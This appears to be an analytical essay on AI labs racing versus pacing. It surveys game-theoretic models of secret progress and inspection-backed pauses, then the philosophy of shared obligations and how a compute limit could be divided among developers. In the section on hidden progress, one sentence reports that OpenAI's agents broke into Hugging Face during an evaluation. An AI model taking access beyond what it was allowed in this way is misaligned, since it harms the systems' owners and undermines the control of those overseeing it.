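Pacing is better for both firms, but the prisoner's dilemma shows that this isn't enough to make it an equilibrium. Pacing can be stable here because the firms see each other's progress and respond immediately. If one of two tied firms speeds up, the other falls behind for an instant and then races to keep level, so the first firm gets no lead and both end up in a race they dislike.

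The equilibria that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study are Markov perfect, which means that a firm's choice depends only on the current state of the race and is the best available in every state. The pacing profile is an equilibrium of this kind if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and the racing profile is one if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α. The upper cutoff depends on α itself and not only on α − β. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.15:

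| Hazard above the threshold | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| From 0.05 to 0.15 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 0.15 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is the point where pacing and racing are equally good for both firms. Below it, either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of the joint race by racing alone, so no promise of pacing can stop it from racing.

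The upper cutoff applies to a firm that is slightly ahead, on the threshold, with a rival that never slows down. By slowing from full speed to 0.5, this firm gives up 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of yearly profit growth and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. It slows down alone only if the hazard is above 0.15. When both firms slow down, each gives up 0.15 but regains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 because its rival's slower progress hurts it less. Joint restraint therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by only 0.05, and the regained 0.10 accounts for the entire gap between the two cutoffs.

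We can't tell whether two firms could get stuck in a race just from how much better pacing is for both. At a hazard of 0.10, the pacing and racing profiles are both equilibria, even though pacing is worth a third more. If α were 0.15 and β were 0.05, pacing and racing would still be worth 6.67 and 5, but the upper cutoff would fall to 0.075, which is below the hazard, so the racing profile would no longer be an equilibrium.

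Where both profiles are equilibria, which one the firms play depends on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with different numbers, in which the hazard grows with distance above the threshold. One firm is on the threshold with a small lead. Racing at once is worth 0.345 per unit of its current profit. Slowing until its rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, so the firm prefers to race. By the model's formulas, slowing is worth about 0.370 if the rival starts pacing once the two are level.

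Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example with α = 0.3, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and at a hazard of 0.10 the pacing profile is the only equilibrium. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later part of the race.

Restraint can also come too late. Two tied firms that are D units above the threshold could pause until safety catches up, but their existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime. With g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.10, pausing is worth 3.33 + 3.33e^(−0.6D) and racing on is worth 5, so pausing is better only if D is below about 1.16. Firms that race from the threshold pass that point after 2.3 years. From then on, safety would need at least 2.3 years to catch up, and both firms would rather race forever than pause that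 long, although both would have preferred pacing at the start.

### When developers can hide their progress

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival observes the capability only at deployment, which is also when the capability starts to produce profits and risk. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps pacing builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices. The rival can then race too but can never close the gap, because neither firm can exceed full speed.

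With α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and a hazard of 0.10, the value of cheating works out as follows. Until the rival finds out, the cheater's profits grow at 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 a year. This cancels the discount rate and leaves only the hazard of 0.10, so these years are worth 10(1 − e^(−0.1L)). Once the rival responds, the rest of the race is worth 5 per unit of profit at that point, or 5e^(−0.1L) from the start. Cheating is therefore worth

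10 − 5e^(−0.1L).

With no lag this is 5, well below the 6.67 from pacing. It reaches 6.67 when L is about 4 years, and with a longer lag, joint pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is 0.06 instead of 0.10, pacing is only slightly better than racing, and it stops being an equilibrium when the lag exceeds about eight months. At 0.05, any lag is too long. A pause that both firms want can therefore fail just because each could hide its progress from the other. Once the hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag is. But racing together is also an equilibrium outcome at any lag, because a tied firm that slows down alone does not lower the frontier.

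Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, with access to internal models, could shorten the lag. A developer can admit evaluators on its own, and doing so may help sustain restraint that only all developers together can guarantee, because it makes the developer's own cheating visible and so less attractive. It does not show what a rival is doing, so each firm needs the other to be open too.

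The assumption that undeployed models pose no risk is doubtful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, not while working for customers. If undeployed models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret bears some of the risk before it earns anything from its lead, so cheating is less tempting than the calculation implies.

*Racing to Ruin* instead assumes that a firm that stops can never restart and that the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so the danger ends when both firms stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, then in every equilibrium the race ends by the point where a firm racing alone would want to stop. A firm at that point can safely stop first, because it knows its rival will see this and have no reason to go on.

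Even so, the firms stop later than they would like. With α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and a hazard that grows with capability, both would prefer to stop together when the hazard reaches 0.1, but in every equilibrium they race until it reaches 0.3. Each firm considers its own gain from progress and ignores the loss to its rival. If the hazard doubles every year, they race about 19 months too long.

Slow news can keep rival firms from stopping at all. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and if that takes too long on average, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Faster news usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh find that partial transparency can be worse than very little when each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. In one of their examples, a firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about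 2.3 periods on average, the firms can still stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be slow and dangerous. If news takes between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, waiting is quick and safe enough to be tempting, so both firms wait and neither stops. If news is faster still, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and rely on the rival to follow.

### How long states have to answer a secret advance

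Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, China and the United States would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would stop advancing the frontier in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, but no higher authority could force either country to comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how long each country would have to respond if the other secretly resumed, and whether that would be long enough.

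Gan's follower is six months behind the leader. If it starts a secret advance when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch the stopped leader. An advance that starts later takes less time, because computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause while the capability gap stays the same. A follower that starts 12 months into the pause needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts 24 months in needs only 5.7.

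Gan builds this shrinking window into a game in which each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances without an answer and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, inspectors may discover a secret advance in time for the other country to restart, which returns both to the race. If they do so with probability q, compliance is at least as good as cheating when

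2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q), or q ≥ 0.32.

Inspectors can therefore be fairly slow at first. With a 12-month window, they can take an average of 31 months to discover an advance. A shorter window requires faster detection, which costs more. Each country pays 27 units multiplied by the monthly rate of detection, and it agrees to the pause only if the pause is still worth more, after that cost, than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

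| Month of the pause | Months left to answer a secret advance | Monthly detection rate needed | Payoff from pausing after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The pause stops being worth its cost in month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would be willing to pay them. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, that date moves up to month 10.9. The same happens if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, when the scheduled restart is close enough to make cheating pointless. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause.

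When rivals are closer together, the follower catches up sooner. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement can start at the original monitoring cost.

Gan concludes that whether Plan A's five-year pause would last its full term depends on the cost of monitoring, the speed of response and verified safety commitments. His main example covers 36 months, but one variation comes closer to Plan A's length, with a planned pause of 72 months and a slower takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists). Support for the agreement still ends in month 19.1. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and each can verify that the other does it, support lasts until month 27.8. On these inputs, a five-year pause would fail well before its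 end. Gan suggests that a longer agreement could require faster detection as time passes, or schedule an earlier restart.

The threat to restart must also be credible. In the game, a country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. These payoffs are based on a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if both race, but the risk is 80 percent in Gan's simulations of the same scenario. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather wait than race, and the follower knows it. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

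Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In his calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage of AI development first. If only finishing first matters, this follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. Gan's clock is a serious constraint only if a temporary lead is dangerous, for example because a country could use it to attack or coerce the other.

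### Limits of restraint without an enforcer

All three models have two players, although there are more than two frontier developers. Fudenberg and Koh note that the result in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops. Threats are harder to use in larger groups. If one of five developers breaks a pause, the other four can punish it only by racing, which harms them too. They may prefer to tolerate the breach, and a developer that expects this has less reason to comply.

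The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also care only about their own profits. At a hazard of 0.04 a year, racing is worth 1/0.14 = 7.14 to each firm and pacing is worth 6.67, so they race. Over ten years above the threshold, that hazard amounts to a 33 percent chance of disaster. Firms can therefore judge the risk correctly, see everything their rivals do, and still choose a race that the public would not accept.

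Without an enforcer, reciprocity can sustain arrangements that suit both rivals, including some that make things worse for the public. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to the whole history of the race, they find equilibria that give both firms higher payoffs than pacing does. The firms take turns developing above the safety threshold, and each tolerates the other's risky advance because its own turn will come. With r = 0.2, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, this is possible at a hazard of 0.08.

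The models also assume that everyone knows the hazard and the position of the safety threshold. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.04 and the other believes it is 0.10, the first prefers racing, which is enough to end the pacing. Developers may also misread each other. If both firms use a grim trigger at a hazard of 0.10, and false alarms set off a permanent race at a rate of 0.1 a year, the value of pacing falls from 6.67 to 6.0, which removes 40 percent of its advantage over racing. A milder response does less damage. In the pacing profile, for example, a firm that falls behind catches up and then resumes pacing with its rival, if they are not too far above the threshold.

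Two well-informed firms may fail to pace even if both prefer it. According to the folk theorem, which *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) summarises, sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. A joint pause may be one such outcome, and an endless race is usually another. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in Gan's game after both countries have paid for monitoring. For the firm with the small lead, slowing down was worth 0.370 or 0.340 depending on what its rival did later, so a developer needs some reason to expect that its rival will join in. Pledges and contracts are two ways to provide that reason.

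## Can rival developers share an obligation, and what would it ask of each?

People who say that AI developers ought to slow down together seem to assign an obligation to the developers as a group. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a board and a chief executive who can delay a training run. The group of frontier developers has no board, budget or way of making decisions, and its members compete for the same customers. It isn't obvious that such a group can have an obligation.

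The objection relies on the principle that "only agents can bear duties", which *Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) quotes from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. The reason is that only agents can act. Lawford-Smith adds that grouping people together does not make them an agent. They need some organisation, such as a procedure for making decisions, and until they have it there is no agent to hold the obligation. On this view, the furniture removal company can have an obligation to lift the piano, but a crowd on the stairs cannot.

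### Organisations, individuals and several people together

An organised body can have a duty of its own. In an example from Schulz, a university's student climate society has a duty to organise a protest against the university's investments in fossil fuels. AI developers could create such a body, for example an association with the power to limit training, and it could then have duties too.

Duties that each developer can satisfy alone, such as publishing risk reports on its own models, need no such body.

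A joint duty belongs to several people together, not to an organisation or to any one of them. Schwenkenbecher compares holding such a duty to playing a duet, which neither player can do alone. She imagines three people who ought to move a heavy table that only two can lift at a time. They can't each have a duty to lift, because a third person would get in the way. Any two of them would do, so assigning the duty to a particular pair would be arbitrary. She concludes that all three hold the duty jointly. Each then has an individual duty to help ensure that two lift and the third stays clear.

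Someone who rejects joint duties could explain the case differently. Under Lawford-Smith's rule for organised groups in which extra help does harm, each member should take a share of the work unless they reasonably believe that enough others will. If the rule also applies to strangers, it prescribes the right action for each of the three. Schwenkenbecher objects that, on explanations of this kind, everybody has a duty to contribute but nobody has a duty to get the table moved. She reports that Lawford-Smith accepts this implication.

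### When strangers can act together

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that a random collection of people can be to blame for failing to form a group that could have acted. Lawford-Smith illustrates this with her piano example. Suppose the four removal men run away in panic and four strangers come down the stairs. The strangers can see that the child needs help and that they can lift the piano only by coordinating, so on Held's view they may be to blame if they don't try to organise themselves.

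Schwenkenbecher's *Getting Our Act Together* describes a larger crowd that succeeded. A man became trapped between a commuter train and the platform at a station in Perth, Australia, and dozens of people pushed the train until it tilted away from him. No commuter could have freed him alone, and the group had no leader or procedure beforehand. Schwenkenbecher thinks they shared an obligation because they could help him together, but she does not claim that they had become a single agent.

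She calls this joint ability. Two agents have the joint ability to produce a result if they meet three conditions:

- Each has an available action such that the two actions, done properly, produce the result.
- They can perform both actions together.
- Each can perform their own action as a contribution to the joint effort.

The last condition excludes results that people could produce only by accident. During the industrial revolution, people could have burned less coal, which would have slowed global warming. But they didn't know about the greenhouse effect, so they couldn't have burned less coal in order to prevent warming. Schwenkenbecher concludes that they lacked the joint ability to prevent it.

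Ability can also change quickly. Beachgoers who can't reach a drowning swimmer now may be able to in five minutes if they form a human chain. Felix Pinkert, another philosopher who defends joint obligations, therefore thinks we have to specify when a group is supposed to have such an obligation. Whether the group has the necessary ability at that time is largely a question of fact.

Having the ability does not yet mean having the obligation. For Schwenkenbecher, people share an obligation that holds after they have weighed everything else only if each of them, thinking conscientiously:

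- has reason to believe that the joint option is morally best;
- has reason to include that option when deciding what to do;
- has reason to work out her own part from it, and is able to do so;
- has no more important obligation, would not carry an undue burden, and can bring about the result with the others.

The middle two conditions describe what Schwenkenbecher calls "we-reasoning". A commuter who reasons this way starts with the best thing the commuters can all do together, which is to tilt the train, and works out her part from that. She could instead ask what she should do given what the others are likely to do, and stay where she is if she expects them to stay too. In Regan's two-button case, we-reasoning leads Whiff to push.

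Wringe goes further and says that the group itself has the obligation, even if it is not an agent. He has in mind groups such as the inhabitants of a town or the witnesses to a murder, though he denies that just any collection of people can have obligations. His main argument is that we sometimes need the group's obligation to explain the obligations of its members. Schulz uses the climate society to make the same point. Aisha has to get permission for the protest from the authorities, and her mother does not, because only Aisha belongs to the group that ought to hold it. If the group's duty explains the individual duties, a list of those duties can't replace it, because the list would leave out the reason for them. Wringe still thinks that groups could not have had different obligations unless some individuals had different ones too.

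This argument works better for a society that already exists than for strangers. Aisha's duty comes partly from a role she accepted when she joined the society. A commuter on the platform accepted no role, and the trapped man's need may be enough to explain why the commuter should push.

### Readiness to do one's part

Aas thinks that unorganised groups can have obligations because they can act. He begins by asking what a group's obligation would require of its members, using the example of the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards. In his example, only the guards can remove the murderous emperor, and no guard can do it alone. They are under surveillance and cannot plan together. A guard who strikes will die horribly if the others don't join in.

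No guard has a duty to strike first under these conditions, because none can be confident that the others will follow. But any guard who would not have joined in even if sure of the others is at fault, although the willing guards also do nothing. This fault is close to that of the doctor Slice, who would have stayed at home even if Patch had been willing to operate. Aas infers that members of a group with an obligation must be prepared to do their part if they become sufficiently sure that the others will do theirs. How sure they have to be depends on what happens if an attempt fails.

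Aas uses this to build a tentative definition: a group has an obligation to do something if and only if its members each have an obligation to be prepared to do their part, and the group would be likely enough to succeed if they were all prepared. He takes a case from Collins, in which beachgoers can save a swimmer only by forming a human chain, and shows three ways they might not have an obligation. If the water is full of sharks, they may not have sufficient reason to be prepared to go in. If too few of them can swim, they can't do their parts. And if they share no language, they may all be prepared but still unable to coordinate.

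The definition doesn't mention decision procedures, so Aas still has to address the principle that only agents have duties. He accepts the principle but argues that the beachgoers are an agent if they can act together, because an agent is a thing that can act. Suppose they shout to each other, search for a way to reach the swimmer, and fail. It seems right to say that they tried to save her. This can't mean that each of them tried to save her, because each knew that saving her alone was impossible. So Aas argues that the group itself tried.

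He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, and it does rely heavily on ordinary speech. People also say that the markets panicked, without believing that markets have fears. The definition of a group's obligation is more persuasive than the claim about agency, and it would still hold even if "they tried" were just a loose way of saying that several people each tried to help.

Aas also thinks his method is safer than Wringe's. If a group's obligation were enough to show that it can act, we would lose a useful way to reject exaggerated claims about what groups ought to do. Under Aas's definition, a critic can still object that the group would fail even if every member were ready.

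### The case for individual duties only

Collins thinks the beachgoers have no shared obligation until they have organised themselves. Before that, each has an individual duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act, which Collins calls a collectivisation duty. She also describes duties to be responsive, which means adjusting one's actions to the others' in order to put the situation right.

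Lawford-Smith sees a difficulty in any duty to organise. People have to organise together, so a beachgoer may be obliged to organise only if she reasonably believes the others will too. If she doubts it, perhaps she should first try to get them to organise, but whether that is worthwhile also depends on them. The chain of conditions ends only when she reaches something she can expect the others to do.

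Aas objects that the view gives the wrong explanation when everyone is lazy. Suppose no beachgoer tries to help and the swimmer drowns. This is a serious moral failure, but no single beachgoer could have got the others to organise, so it is hard to see how each had a duty to try. Collins could reply that none of them checked whether the others would help, which would have taken almost no effort. A beachgoer who shouts for help and hears no answer has done her duty, but none of these beachgoers shouted.

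The two sides disagree less about what individuals should do than about who failed. Both think each beachgoer should look for others who are willing to help and try to organise them. Aas adds that the beachgoers as a group ought to have saved the swimmer. The objection about agency therefore has limited practical force for AI developers. A company can't excuse itself on the grounds that "the developers" are not an organisation, because even on the stricter view it may have a duty to help create one.

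### Testing the conditions on frontier developers

The developers are in some ways better placed than strangers on a beach. There are few of them, they know who the others are, and they have months to decide, while the commuters had seconds. Schwenkenbecher thinks joint efforts in small groups often succeed because members keep reassuring each other. The heads of AI companies can do this in person or in public, as Hassabis and Amodei did in January 2026.

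Communication between companies can still be difficult, and Amodei expects some coordination to run into legal obstacles. Aas and Lawford-Smith disagree about a similar but much harsher case, whether the German army had an obligation to overthrow Hitler. Lawford-Smith argues that it had none because it lacked the ability. Informants were everywhere, and an officer who began to plan a coup would probably have died for it. Aas replies that the answer depends on whether the officers could have removed the barriers to trusting each other. AI companies can ask a government to permit safety agreements or host the talks, at far less risk than the officers faced, so a legal obstacle is a poor excuse if they never try to remove it.

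Shared awareness is harder to judge. The statements of November 30 show that both OpenAI and Anthropic worry about how fast capabilities are growing, and many employees had already said so in "Pacing the Frontier". But people who agree about a danger may disagree about the remedy. Schwenkenbecher says that a joint obligation can lapse if people reasonably disagree about which joint option is best and can't resolve the disagreement, or if they reasonably believe that something they can do alone is better. Amodei considers a complete stop undesirable and favours pacing. If his view is reasonable, then by Schwenkenbecher's criteria Anthropic has no joint obligation to stop completely, but it might have one to help limit the speed of progress.

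This lets any developer easily excuse itself if its own opinion decides the matter. A company that expects to profit from racing may sincerely come to believe that the world is safest with that company in the lead. Schwenkenbecher's conditions are stricter because they depend on what an agent has reason to believe after conscientiously examining the evidence available to her. A developer would have to look for evidence against the convenient belief, for example by asking outsiders to compare its safeguards with its rivals'.

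Outsiders create a further problem, because a group of developers can restrain only its own members. Suppose that three developers have models that score 100, 95 and 80, and that none can gain more than 10 points a year. If the two leaders agree not to go above 100, the third needs at least two years to reach that level. The leaders can therefore guarantee a two-year delay, but not a permanent ceiling. They might share an obligation to secure that delay, but only a larger group could have an obligation to maintain the ceiling. Aas thinks that who counts as a beachgoer depends on whose willingness to help could make a difference, and by that standard the third developer already belongs to the group that must maintain the ceiling.

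A developer may also have reasons not to contribute. Wringe suggests that a corporation's duty to treat its employees fairly might sometimes give way to its duty to shareholders, but that its duty not to have the heads of rival companies killed never does. Duties to investors could outweigh a small contribution to safety. But if a race carries anything like the risks in Gan's or in Roussel and colleagues' models, it is hard to believe that those duties outweigh taking part in a restraint that would work.

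The conditions therefore fit some joint measures much better than others. Developers already have the people and information they need to agree on a common measure of capability or a temporary limit. An indefinite worldwide pause, however, depends on companies that may not exist yet and on governments that disagree about whether it is desirable.

### Companies, governments and researchers

Aas opens his paper with the German invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1939, which the other great powers denounced but did not stop. He thinks they should have intervened earlier. But each power was a large group of people, and internal politics may have left some powers unable to do their part. If so, Aas says, they had no obligation to act together, and their inaction was not wrong, though it was very bad.

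A company could offer the same excuse. Its chief executive may want to slow down while its board refuses, or its investors may be able to replace both. But an outsider should ask when the company became unable to stop. If its founders accepted contracts last year that make a pause impossible this year, they may have failed in a duty then. And a board that could vote for a pause but chooses not to is unwilling rather than unable.

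The people inside a company have to carry out its share of a joint duty. Schulz notes that when a member of a group is itself a group, its share has to be divided again until it reaches individuals. For example, if a company has to open its training records to inspectors, its board has to approve access, its lawyers have to draft the terms, and its engineers have to keep records that are useful to the inspectors.

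Researchers at different companies can also form a group. Those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", for example, could jointly refuse to do certain kinds of work or agree to report violations, but they can't set their employers' computing budgets. A researcher's duties to this group may conflict with her duties under an agreement between developers, for instance if that agreement requires her employer to keep secret information that the researchers have agreed to disclose.

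Governments that shared a duty would have to do different things from companies, such as pass laws and negotiate treaties, because they can restrain unwilling developers within their borders. The companies would still have their own duty, because governments need their information and technical help. A company's willingness to slow down does not release a government either, since a newcomer might be less willing.

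### What a joint duty would ask of a willing developer

Suppose developers share an obligation to keep to a common limit. Each developer's most obvious duty, if the others are willing to do their part, is to keep its own training within its share of the limit.

Aas argues that being prepared to do something includes being prepared to take whatever steps are necessary to do it. A diner who knows that a restaurant accepts only cash, but is willing to pay only by card, isn't really willing to pay. Aas applies this to officers in the German army. If they could have coordinated only by giving up a code of honour that forbade them to deceive the secret police, then being ready to act included being ready to give up the code.

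One of these steps is for a developer to tell the others that it is willing to accept a limit. If every company would accept one but each keeps quiet for fear of seeming weak to investors, they may never find out that they agree. The signal needs to be specific enough to act on. Rivals can respond more easily to a chief executive who says which measure of capability he would accept than to one who says he would support "the right kind of coordination".

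Verification is another step, since hidden progress can undermine pacing that both firms want, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A developer that says it is ready to slow down but refuses all inspection isn't ready in Aas's sense, at least if its rivals can't reasonably trust it without inspection. It should help develop inspection methods that protect developers' trade secrets, because the others may have good reasons to refuse methods that don't.

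Binding rules can assure each developer that its rivals face the same limit, just as the local council told each neighbour on the lake that the other had received the same instruction. A law can also add a penalty, which gives companies another reason to trust each other. If a voluntary limit would probably collapse, a developer's part includes supporting a rule that would hold. The developer need not support every bill that limits AI, and it should not use safety rules to burden smaller competitors.

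Lawford-Smith reaches similar conclusions without appealing to unorganised groups. She borrows the legal idea of joint and several liability, under which each debtor can owe the whole debt if the others fail to pay. Since one man can't lift the piano alone, she interprets the idea as responsibility for persuading the others to do their share, or for coordinating the effort. A leading developer could take on this duty, since its rivals are more likely to believe in a limit if the leader would lose something by accepting it.

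These preparations can be expensive, and Aas counts their cost when he asks whether members have sufficient reason to take part. A small company could not afford to design inspection methods for the whole industry and could reasonably leave most of that work to larger companies, which raises the question of how to divide it.

### Why the group's duty does not fix the shares

Schulz argues that a group's duty hardly ever determines what each member must do. A person can accept that we ought to stop climate change and still not know what they ought to do about it. Deriving each member's duty from the group's requires what Schulz calls a distributive scheme, a rule for dividing up the work, and that scheme needs its own moral defence.

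He compares this to dividing a birthday cake. Ten guests together have a claim to the whole cake, and most people would infer that each should get a tenth. The inference depends on the further assumption that guests should get equal shares. The host could instead give larger slices to hungrier guests, just make sure everybody gets some, or hold a lottery.

Duties leave just as many possibilities open. Suppose the climate society's protest requires a permit, a social media campaign and a banner, and that Aisha, Betty and Carlos must each do one of these. There are still six ways to assign the tasks, and more if they can split them. A trained lifeboat crew settled who does what before launching, when it assigned positions, whereas bystanders who take the same boat still have to work out who steers. Competing AI developers have no assigned positions, so in this respect they are like the bystanders.

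Suppose, for example, that three developers, A, B and C, now use 8, 4 and 3 units of computing power, 15 in total, and have a joint obligation to use no more than 10. Each row of the table adds up to 10, so any of them would satisfy the obligation.

| Rule | A (now 8) | B (now 4) | C (now 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Equal shares, but nobody may grow | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
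| Proportional cuts | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Equal cuts | 6.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| A minimum of 2.5, then proportional | 3.83 | 3.17 | 3 |

Equal shares treat the limit like the cake. The argument for them is that no developer has a special claim to the risk the world can tolerate, and having raced harder in the past is a poor reason to receive more of it. They also give B and C a chance to catch up, so an agreement made for safety does not protect A from competition. But A would have to cut its use by 58 percent and B by 17 percent, while C could increase its use by 11 percent, which seems odd under a limit meant to restrain developers. The rule in the second row prevents C's increase by holding C at 3 units and dividing the remaining 7 between A and B.

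Any rule that sets shares by counting companies also gives them an incentive to split. If A split into two firms, there would be four equal shares of 2.5 units, and A's two successors would have 5 units in total instead of 3.33.

Under proportional cuts, each developer gives up a third of what it uses. This respects existing commitments to staff and customers, and A, B and C keep their relative positions, so none has to fear losing its place by joining. A is more likely to accept such a rule, and its acceptance is needed because if A stays at 8 and the other two need more than 2 units between them, they can't keep the total below 10. A company gains nothing by splitting under this rule, because the two halves would together receive what the whole would have.

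The proportional rule is flawed because it rewards whoever used the most computing power. If A expected negotiations and raised its use from 8 to 12 beforehand, its share would rise from 5.33 to 6.32, while B's would fall to 2.11 and C's to 1.58. The developers could prevent this by basing shares on use in a year before the talks began, but A would still benefit from having expanded earlier than the others. C could fairly complain that it must give up a third of its computing power to solve a problem that A contributed more to.

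Giving up the same percentage also doesn't mean making the same sacrifice. Lawford-Smith thinks that shares should depend on capacity, so a strong removal man should take more of the piano's weight than a weak one, just as the rich should give more to charity than the poor. If A can halve its use of computing power and remain profitable while C would go bankrupt after losing a third, A would have to give up more under this principle than under the proportional rule. But the principle leaves open which capacity matters, so A might reply that it also has a greater capacity to use computing power safely, and that the developers should leave more of it with whoever runs the best safety research.

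Another approach is to meet every developer's basic needs first. Suppose each needs 2.5 units to keep its existing systems secure and study their risks. Proportional cuts would leave C with only 2, which could make the limit less safe than intended. Giving each developer 2.5 units first uses 7.5, and dividing the remaining 2.5 in proportion to current use brings A to 3.83, B to 3.17 and C to 3. C then keeps what it has now, and A makes most of the cut.

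For this kind of limit, a guaranteed minimum followed by proportional shares seems easier to defend than either simple rule, because it protects safety work and still gives some weight to existing commitments. But it depends on an honest estimate of the minimum, and each developer would have a reason to exaggerate its needs.

Collins proposes that the members use the group's decision procedure to assign roles that together suffice for the task. Schulz points out that this leaves open which of the sufficient divisions is right. The proposal also requires a decision procedure, which rival developers would first have to create. They could ask a government or a neutral arbitrator to choose the division, or agree on a rule before anyone knows how much computing power each will be using when the limit takes effect.

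Schwenkenbecher regards fairness as secondary in urgent cases. According to Schulz, she allows that someone may reduce his contribution to a colleague's farewell present if the others are not paying their fair share, but thinks this much harder to justify when a life is at stake. Schulz accepts the point for emergencies but denies that they are typical, since people argue about shares in most cases that matter, including climate change. A limit on AI training could be an emergency measure or one of these more typical cases. If the developers have a year before they need the limit, they have time to argue about how to divide it. If the danger is immediate and the only limit on offer is the proportional one, C may have good reason to think that it deserves 3.33 units instead of 2. But if C uses 3.33 while A and B keep to their shares, the total is 11.33, which exceeds the limit.

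## Must a developer hold back if its rivals do not?

If developers A and B ignored the limit of 10 units and kept using 8 and 4, the total would exceed it even if C shut down. C could still cut its own use from 3 units to 2, as the proportional rule requires. But the cut might achieve nothing or help a less careful rival, and C would be making a sacrifice that A and B refuse to make. The first two worries can't both be right about the same cut, since a cut that changes nothing can't make things worse.

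### "If I don't, someone else will"

A scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but adds, truthfully, that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. The philosopher Glover (2003) uses this example to introduce a family of excuses in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 paper.

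Glover partly accepts the excuse. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of the paper for an ethics course, he holds that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference, but he thinks people often claim that their acts make no difference when they do. One cause is what he calls a size illusion. For example, a donor concludes that because a donation won't end a famine, it won't make a significant difference to anyone, although it may save somebody's life. A developer makes the same mistake if it concludes that its pause would not reduce the risk because the pause would not stop the race. In Gan's model of three developers, if one stops completely, the race continues but a catastrophe becomes less likely.

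A developer that drops a safety practice because some rivals have dropped it also gives the developers that still follow it one more reason to do the same, so the effect can spiral. Similarly, when a political party loses votes, more of its supporters conclude that voting for it is pointless, and each defection encourages the next.

Glover also discusses what would happen if people generally believed that acts which make no difference are permissible. They would use bad versions of the argument to justify terrible behaviour, so it might be better if the few who understood it kept it to themselves. An AI company that publishes its reasons for continuing can't keep the argument to itself, and its rivals can copy it whether or not it is true of them.

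Whether someone else will do the work is a factual question. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, once gave a lot of weight to replaceability. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had chosen another career, another surgeon might have performed most of them, so her choice of career may have saved far fewer than 100 lives. Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, explains that the organisation changed its mind because employers often can't find a suitable substitute when someone turns down a skilled job, and leave it unfilled.

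If a frontier developer stopped, its rivals could probably hire some of its engineers and rent some of its chips, but not immediately. Even if a rival would eventually build the same model, it would often do so later. If a company would finish a dangerous model in 12 months and its nearest rival in 15, the company's pause would delay the model by three months. How much that delay helps depends on what safety researchers and governments do with the time.

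The replaceability argument is also awkward for a company that calls itself unusually careful. If rivals would soon do everything the company does, including its safety work, then its presence doesn't make the race safer either. To use the argument, the company has to argue that a rival would match its capabilities while being less careful.

### Small and uncertain contributions

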